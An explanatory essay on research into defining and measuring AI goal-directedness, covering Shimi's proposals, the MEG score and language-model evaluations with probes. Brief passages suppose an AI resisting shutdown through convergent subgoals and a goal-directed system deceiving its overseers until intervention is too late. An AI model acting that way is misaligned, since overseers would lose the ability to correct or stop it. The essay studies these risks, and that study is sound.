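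Rogers proposed, in a post on LessWrong, to solve this by including the wasp's mistakes in the explanation. The wasp wants to bring food back to the nest, but it overestimates its chance of getting out again. Mistaken or limited beliefs can explain much behaviour that looks irrational. Suppose a nutritious berry is worth 2 to an animal and a poisonous one −100, and the animal cannot tell them apart. If more than about one berry in fifty is poisonous, the animal does best to avoid both kinds, though an observer who can see the difference may wonder why it leaves good food alone.

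An explanation now has four adjustable parts: the system's picture of the world, its goal, the limits on its knowledge and the limits on its reasoning. Rogers conjectured that any one of them, if complicated enough, can fit any behaviour while the others stay as simple as possible. Shah had shown this for goals, and an argument by the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong more or less shows it for reasoning. For example, the wasp might want to stay out of traps but always pick the worst action for that goal. This explanation predicts its flight into the trap exactly as well as "it wants the trap and reasons perfectly", and takes only a little longer to state. A limit on the complexity of goals, such as Shimi's, therefore constrains only one of the four parts.

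Rogers concluded that one would have to compare whole classes of explanations while controlling their complexity. In the fourth post, published in August 2022, Rogers was still working out how to measure the complexity of turning one model into another, such as the real world into the wasp's picture of it. The funding had ended by then, and Rogers left the final formula to future posts.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

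Shimi's numbers also can't be calculated for real systems, partly because no program can compute *K* in general. In 2024, Xu and Rivera noted in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that the most rigorous definitions are difficult to compute in real-world settings. *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by Matt MacDermott and three colleagues, offers a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, which a laptop can calculate for small problems. Like the intentional stance, MEG depends on how well a goal predicts what a system does.

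Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. The mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1, and missing it −1. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each average utility the mouse could achieve, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. Entropy measures randomness, and choosing the most random behaviour avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its level of success.
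2. Pick the one that best predicts the real mouse. Here it goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8.
3. Average the logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's moves: 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.
4. Subtract the same figure for blind guessing, which is ln 0.5 = −0.69.

The score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

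For a single decision like this one, the behaviours in step 1 all have the form

P(*a*) = exp(β*U*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β*U*(*a*′))

where *U*(*a*) is the expected utility of action *a*, the sum runs over all available actions, and β sets how strongly utility drives the choice. Adding 90 to both utilities multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount, which cancels out. Doubling them halves the β that fits best. Either way the prediction stays at 0.8 and the score at 0.19.

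MacDermott and his colleagues prove that this holds in general, so MEG avoids the specific fault Wentworth found. If utility is multiplied by *a* and increased by *b*, behaviours that averaged *u* now average *au* + *b*, and step 1 yields the same set. The proof even allows *a* to be negative, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19 for the goal of getting it. The researchers mention that such a score could carry a minus sign, but they omit it for simplicity. Wentworth's broader complaint still has some force, since the idea of goal-directedness doesn't determine which version is right.

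Shah's triviality argument applies here too. If goals can be about the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score. With MEG, researchers can avoid this by restricting goals to other things, such as the state of the environment. The score then depends on what they choose to measure, and a low score may only mean that they overlooked what the system was pursuing.

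In one experiment, an agent crossed a windy 4-by-10 grid beside a cliff. The best policy scored 37.8 for its given reward with one goal square, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. More policies do well when the goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that an agent is aiming at it. Shimi's triviality correction was meant to account for this too. When the researchers searched for the best-fitting utility function instead, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always made for the nearest goal squares and so seemed to be pursuing a narrower and harder goal.

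MEG does less well on two of the review's tests, generalization and far-sightedness. It is weak on generalization because it covers only the situations a system actually meets, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early move takes them to different places. On far-sightedness, MacDermott and his colleagues prove that if a system can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, its score for tomorrow is at least as high as its score for next week. Observers can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal early, but a high score for tomorrow does not show whether the system cares about anything later. The MEG paper does not cite the review, so there is no sign that the review's tests shaped the measure.

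### Separating ability from effort

MEG still mixes goal-directedness with skill. A mouse with poor eyesight may score below a sharp-eyed one that wants the cheese no more. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by asking how far a model uses the abilities it has:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

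Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, full use of its measuring skill would give 18 cm, and its actual towers reach 17 cm. GD is then 2/3. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the skill it has. Adding 90 to all three results does not change GD, because the formula contains only differences.

They cite the review as an example of work that equates goal-directedness with performance and ignores differences in ability. This is only partly fair. The review requires only a minimum of ideal accomplishment, and Shimi had written *Focus* to argue that a bad Go player can still be goal-directed. But the review also predicts that efficiency rises with goal-directedness, and Shimi's formulas for generalization and efficiency measure results without accounting for the system's ability.

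The experiment used blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. Models could measure a block as often as they liked, with a typical error of 10 per cent. There were four tasks:

| Task | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower of two |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, as equal as possible |
| Plan and execute | Build those towers, with a 20 per cent chance that an action goes wrong and a 20 per cent chance of distracting text from Wikipedia |
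| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights in advance |

To estimate ability, Everitt and colleagues tested each part of a task separately. For the tall tower, they measured how far off a model's estimates were when it only had to find one block's height. They then ran 10,000 simulations, each time adding errors of that size to the true heights and picking the two blocks that seemed tallest. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times at each block count (three, four and five).

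Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their scores on information gathering and the combined task were too close to 1 to tell from the data whether they reached it. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, said it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building towers they were told to build, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan them, which lowered their scores. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell well short of what it could do.

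Longer conversations do not fully explain the drop, because the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one by one in a single conversation. The models ranked similarly across the four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task. All eight models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

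The method depends on models trying hard at the small tasks. If a model is careless there too, the method underestimates its ability and overestimates its goal-directedness. The method also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to be brief may stop measuring because it is pursuing brevity, and this would count as a lack of goal-directedness in its score.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) starts from the same problem, which is that an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability to reach it. The researchers gave a language model agent standard tests of ability and then altered its environment in controlled ways. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally hard, but harder tasks and irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected its behaviour. The researchers also trained probes,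 which are simple programs for reading particular information from a network's internal activity, to see whether the model represented what it needed to reach its goal.

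## What a definition should be checked against

Wentworth had complained that several formulas fitted the idea of goal-directedness equally well. Researchers need something to check these formulas against before they can choose among them. Shimi had been arguing about what that should be since the review came out, and he changed his mind within the year.

### Intuitions or risk arguments

The review checked definitions against intuitions. After reading a draft, Shah said its section on explainability was a reasonable account of what people mean by goals. But he wanted a definition that would help him understand AI risk, and he doubted that this one would help much. The review answers that human intuitions about goals are more reliable for systems that goals explain well, so risk scenarios involving such systems deserve more credence. In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo, another alignment researcher,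 also asked for whatever property makes the AI risk arguments work, if there is one.

Shimi called this the backward approach, because it starts from the risk arguments and works back to the concept. The forward approach starts from intuitions about goals. He had planned to pursue both until they met, but in a post published the day after the review he explained why he had dropped the backward approach. He had tried it on Omohundro's derivation of convergent subgoals. Omohundro argues that an AI would improve itself and make itself more rational, and both arguments assume that a goal-directed system does things that clearly make it better at reaching its goal. Shimi found this assumption behind every subgoal in the paper and, as far as he knew, behind every risk argument that uses goal-directedness. The backward approach had led him to the same intuition that the forward approach was trying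 to make exact, so he proposed to test a definition against intuitions first and the risk arguments afterwards.

This argument is weaker than Shimi thought. Dennett's thermostat has a goal, but it does nothing to become a better thermostat. Examining Omohundro's argument shows that it applies only to systems that can consider changing themselves, a narrower class than systems that have goals in the everyday sense.

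Kokotajlo worried about the order of the tests, because a definition might conflict with some intuitions and still work well in the risk arguments. He thought intuitions should guide the search but not be a test that a definition has to pass. Shimi agreed.

Ngo doubted that the two approaches were distinct, because anyone who relies only on intuitions about human goals will probably miss important ideas, and using intuitions about superintelligence is nearly the backward approach already. He also thought it was bad philosophy to look for one fundamental property. Nobody has a formal definition of a table or of democracy, and he expected agency to be a similarly loose cluster of traits. He advised researchers to pick the traits worth including, study how they affect one another, and then break each trait down in the same way. His own version of the backward approach is to work out what thinking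 an AI would need to be dangerous, identify the traits that add much to the danger but little to the AI's abilities, and design training that prevents them.

Shimi replied that his distinction had "felt shakier by the day" and that Ngo had convinced him to drop it. But he still believed there was a core concept, close to human goal-directedness, that researchers could adapt to AI alignment. He took as his example Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who has written on knowledge and causation. Halpern starts from a core idea and adjusts it to the problem, even if the result looks odd compared with ordinary language.

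Another commenter thought the definition should be checked against people. Alignment means building AI that does what humans want, they argued, so the field needs an account of wanting that applies to humans. Shimi answered that Shah's questions were about AI. He agreed that a definition should also cover humans, but expected to learn more by starting with simpler systems.

### Four applications

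In August 2021, Shimi said he had been wrong to reject the backward approach. He credited Wentworth with pushing him to start from applications. In *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness*, he chose four applications and asked what each required of a definition.

Shimi's first application was convergent subgoals. Without them, even a very capable AI would let people shut it down. He wanted high goal-directedness to be necessary for such subgoals but not sufficient, since a strong Go program may be highly goal-directed and do nothing to stay switched on. He planned to list systems with and without each subgoal and look for what they had in common. He also wanted to find out what Alex Turner's theorems about power-seeking require of a policy.

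The constraint is hard to apply. Suppose two small programs each restart the other whenever it stops. They are hard to switch off, but neither plans anything. Either they are highly goal-directed, which seems wrong, or their persistence is not a convergent subgoal because it serves no further aim. The second option is more natural, but it assumes we already know what it means to have an aim.

Shimi also wanted goal-directedness to replace the assumption of optimal policies. Researchers often use the best possible policy for a goal as a stand-in for a system that has the goal, because it is easier to reason about. But nobody has built an optimal policy for any task too large to solve by listing every case, and even AlphaGo is not optimal. A problem that affects only optimal policies may not be worth studying. If it also affects competent systems, researchers who look for it only in optimal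 ones will notice it too late. A definition should therefore include the competent systems people build and weaker ones such as an average chess player, but not every policy.

The third application was inner alignment. Shimi wanted the warnings about mesa-optimizers to apply to any goal-directed system, whether or not it runs an explicit search. Mesa-optimizers should also count as goal-directed, and the new concept should be less confusing than the old one. This is hard to combine with the previous constraint, under which an average chess program has to count as goal-directed, because a program that only looks a few moves ahead on a board cannot deceive its overseers. If goal-directedness comes in degrees, the warnings might apply only above a certain level, but Shimi did not say what that level would be.

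The last application concerned approval-directed systems, which do whatever their overseer would approve of. Shah and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had both suggested that these are less goal-directed than pure maximizers. Their goal is more flexible, and they should lack the usual convergent subgoals. Shimi shared this intuition but had not found a convincing way to express it, so he required a definition to agree with it. This requirement may count against the intentional stance, his favourite definition. "It does what its overseer would approve of" is a short description that could predict much of an approval-directed system's behaviour, so the system might score as high as a maximizer.

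These constraints can rule out definitions, which Shimi's earlier method did poorly. He says that ignoring applications had led him into tangents whose relevance he couldn't check.

### Behaviour or internal structure

Shimi had also argued, in June 2020, that a definition of goal-directedness should be behavioural. People want to know whether goal-directed systems are safe and can compete with other designs, and both depend only on what a system does. If goal-directedness depended on anything else, two equally safe and competitive systems might differ in how goal-directed they were, so it would be a poor guide to safety or competitiveness.

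Shimi used "behaviour" to mean what a system would do in every possible situation. Shah's two tic-tac-toe programs therefore behave differently, even if nobody ever reverses the rules. No observer could collect all this information, so Shimi accepted that in practice people would have to look inside a system to estimate its goal-directedness. He compared this to predicting whether someone will punch you. Knowing whether the person is angry helps, but if real and pretended anger led to the same actions in every situation, the difference would not matter for the prediction.

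Ngo replied that goal-directedness was never supposed to determine safety by itself, so two equally safe systems could well differ in it. Shimi conceded that his argument probably failed, but he still wanted systems with identical behaviour to get the same score for goal-directedness. Ngo thought this requirement made no practical difference, because two generally intelligent systems could behave identically in every situation while thinking differently only if one of them were something like an infinite lookup table. He compared Shimi to someone who tells a rocket engineer that her concept of length must also work for parts travelling at the speed of light.

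Ngo's more practical example was AlphaGo with and without its search. The two versions would be difficult to tell apart from their moves, but knowing which one is playing helps to predict what it will do in a new position. Shimi could accept this, because he thought the purpose of knowing a system's internals was to predict its behaviour better.

He restated his view in August 2021, in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*. He wrote that researchers care about a range of possible behaviours, and that at the time he could not tell whether a given behaviour belonged to it. Even a structural definition would have to pick out structures that produce the right behaviour, so clarifying the range would help either way. He acknowledged that he could be wrong if the range was impossible or too difficult to formalize.

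Deception is the obvious difficulty. Ngo had already raised it in response to the review, and a commenter on the August post added that a goal-directed system could temporarily adopt any behaviour it was physically capable of. Shimi answered that the system must eventually act in a goal-directed way if it is to accomplish its goal. The definition therefore still holds, because "every situation" includes the one in which the system stops pretending. But this answer does not help an overseer who has seen only the other situations, and once the system stops pretending it may be too late to intervene. The commenter suggested that detecting honesty from a system's internals would narrow down what it might do, but Shimi was not sure anyone could detect it.

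### Mark Xu's structural account

Mark Xu, working at MIRI under the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, tried to describe the internal side of goal-directedness directly. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, he illustrates the difference between behaviour and internal structure with finite automata, simple machines that move between a fixed number of states as they read input. A deterministic automaton has one possible next state at each step, while a nondeterministic one may have several. Any nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent that accepts the same inputs, but the equivalent may need exponentially more states, up to 1,024 in place of 10. Someone who sees only the inputs and outputs therefore can't tell which kind of machine is inside, only which description is simpler. A deterministic machine that imitates a nondeterministic one is nondeterministic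 when judged by its behaviour but deterministic when judged by its structure.

Mark Xu calls a system structurally goal-directed if it can be separated into a goal and a process that optimizes for that goal. He adapted four of the review's tests to this idea. One, for example, is that the part of the system that holds the goal should be fairly compact. He dropped far-sightedness because far-sighted and short-sighted systems may differ internally only in a single number that sets how much later rewards count. He thought far-sighted systems were more dangerous but not more goal-directed.

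He then conjectured that the two kinds of goal-directedness occur together, given sufficiently complicated goals and varied environments. A system that reliably achieves its goal would contain explicit optimization, and one that seems to have a simple goal would represent that goal explicitly. He left open whether a large collection of rules of thumb could do the same job. Shimi broadly agreed with the conjectures for systems that are competent and generalize well, but rejected Mark Xu's example of two maze-solvers, one using good rules of thumb and the other systematic search, that could behave identically. Shimi replied that they would differ in some mazes and match only in those somebody had tried.

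If the conjectures are true, the choice between behaviour and structure matters little for advanced systems. But the conjectures depend on the goal being separable from the machinery that pursues it. Carlsmith's *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness* distinguishes systems where the two can be separated neatly from those where they can't.

### Testing a language model both ways

When Ngo argued with Shimi and his collaborators in 2021, he could say there were no advanced systems to observe. That premise is weaker now that capable AI agents exist and researchers can download some of them and examine their internals. Raghu Arghal and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*.

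The model received a complete text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floor to mazes. The researchers made ten grids for each combination of size and wall density and ran the model ten times on each. They stopped a run once it had taken 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest route.

The model's moves were all optimal on open grids, but 66.6 per cent were optimal in the densest mazes. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When there was a locked door, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. But when Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves went towards it. In another grid, which had two equally short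 routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than when there was no key. They suggest that the model had learned from its training data that keys mean progress in games.

The researchers trained probes to decode the model's representation of each square's contents from its internal activity. The decoded maps were about 70 per cent accurate. They were vague about walls, but on average placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions. The researchers could then check whether a mistaken move would have been right if the decoded map had been true.

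| Grid size | Moves optimal on the real grid (%) | Moves optimal on the decoded map (%) | Mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3 | 90.1 | 48.3 |
| 9 | 95.2 | 88.2 | 42.4 |
| 11 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 74.2 |
| 13 | 79.4 | 78.5 | 64.5 |
| 15 | 78.7 | 78.5 | 60.1 |

On average, 57.9 per cent of the mistakes made sense on the decoded map. Someone who saw only the behaviour might take those moves as signs of weak goal-directedness, when the model may have been heading for where it believed the goal was. Rogers's wasp raised the same problem, but here the researchers had independent evidence about the model's beliefs.

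The evidence is limited, though. Some mistakes would match a slightly wrong map by chance, because two of the four moves often lead towards a goal. The real grid also predicted the model's moves at least as well as the decoded map did at every size. The decoded maps did better when the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the model and the goal, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as right.

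The researchers also tried to read the model's plans from its internal activity. A probe predicted the model's next move 66 per cent of the time using activity from after it had reasoned about the problem, compared with 42 per cent using activity from before. The best result for predicting all of the next five moves was 7 per cent, using activity from before the reasoning, while guessing would succeed about 0.1 per cent of the time. The researchers then replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from an altered grid. The model's choice of move changed only when they did this in all layers at once, so they have not shown that the model uses the particular information their probes detected.

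### The case against a definition

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard, in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that neither behaviour nor internals can provide an objective measure of goal-directedness. One of their objections to behavioural measures is that goals can be more or less specific. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or simply to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Each extra condition yields another goal that may fit the same behaviour. Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour is even harder when other agents are involved. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and calculating it takes exponentially more work as the number of possible decisions grows.

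They also object that systems can pursue the same goal by very different internal means, and that the goal may lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse trained to find cheese might be aware only of looking for something yellow. They cite research on mice whose brain activity tracked progress through a task, which doesn't require representing the goal. This counts against Mark Xu's conjecture that a system with a simple goal will represent it explicitly.

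To test the structural approach, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and used a probe to predict from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The probe did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against structural measures in general, because networks that compute the same function can have very different weights, and sorting points into two classes is barely a goal. Arghal and colleagues read their model's activity while it was working and could roughly locate the goal. Running Rajcic and Søgaard's networks on a few sample points would probably also have shown which task each had learned.

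Their conclusion only partly conflicts with Shimi's view. He favoured the intentional stance, on which a system has a goal if assuming one helps to predict its behaviour, and he never required a single objective scale. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that such measures can be useful in suitable settings if researchers state their assumptions. Their point about specific goals is a bigger problem for him. Shimi's March 2021 method could in principle distinguish "any cheese" from "this cheese" by looking at environments where the two goals would lead to different behaviour, but only if he already knew what the system would do in all of them. Rajcic and Søgaard propose watching groups of agents in realistic simulations instead. That would provide more behaviour to study, but somebody would still have to decide which behaviour is worrying.

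Another criticism is that the concept does not deserve the effort. Turner, in *Danger of suggestive terminology*, complains that words such as "goal" and "agent" can lead researchers to assume what they ought to show. He quotes old advice that programmers who name a program's main loop "understand" should rename it "G0034" and see whether anybody still believes it understands. In a footnote, he finds it odd that people say they are worried about goal-directed optimizers, are not sure what those are, and so will work on deconfusion. A LessWrong commenter agreed, comparing this to deconfusing the concept of a chair, and saw no good evidence that goal-directedness is a natural category that a formula could capture.

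Another commenter replied that AI agents are already obviously well described as pursuing the goals people give them as instructions. The dragon comparison is therefore out of date, at least for goals of that kind. The chair comparison is better, and Ngo had said much the same about tables. But whether a vague concept needs to be made more precise depends on its use. A customs officer who has to tax chairs and not stools must decide whether a stool is a chair, even though most people can leave that uncertain. Shah asked whether engineers could avoid a danger by building systems without goals, and answering that requires classifying borderline systems. The four applications of August 2021 are therefore Shimi's best reply to this criticism, which applies more strongly to his earlier search for a core concept.

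### How the project ended

Shimi ended the post on applications by writing that only the work was left, and he invited interested readers to contact him. He does not seem to have published the studies it outlines, such as the comparison of systems with and without each convergent subgoal. The formula that Rogers postponed in August 2022 does not seem to have appeared either.

A commenter later asked Shimi for a retrospective on the project. He replied that he could probably write one "with a bit of rereading" and asked what would be of interest. The commenter wanted to know what Shimi had done right and wrong in his method, and what his earlier self had most needed to hear. Shimi does not appear to have written the retrospective.
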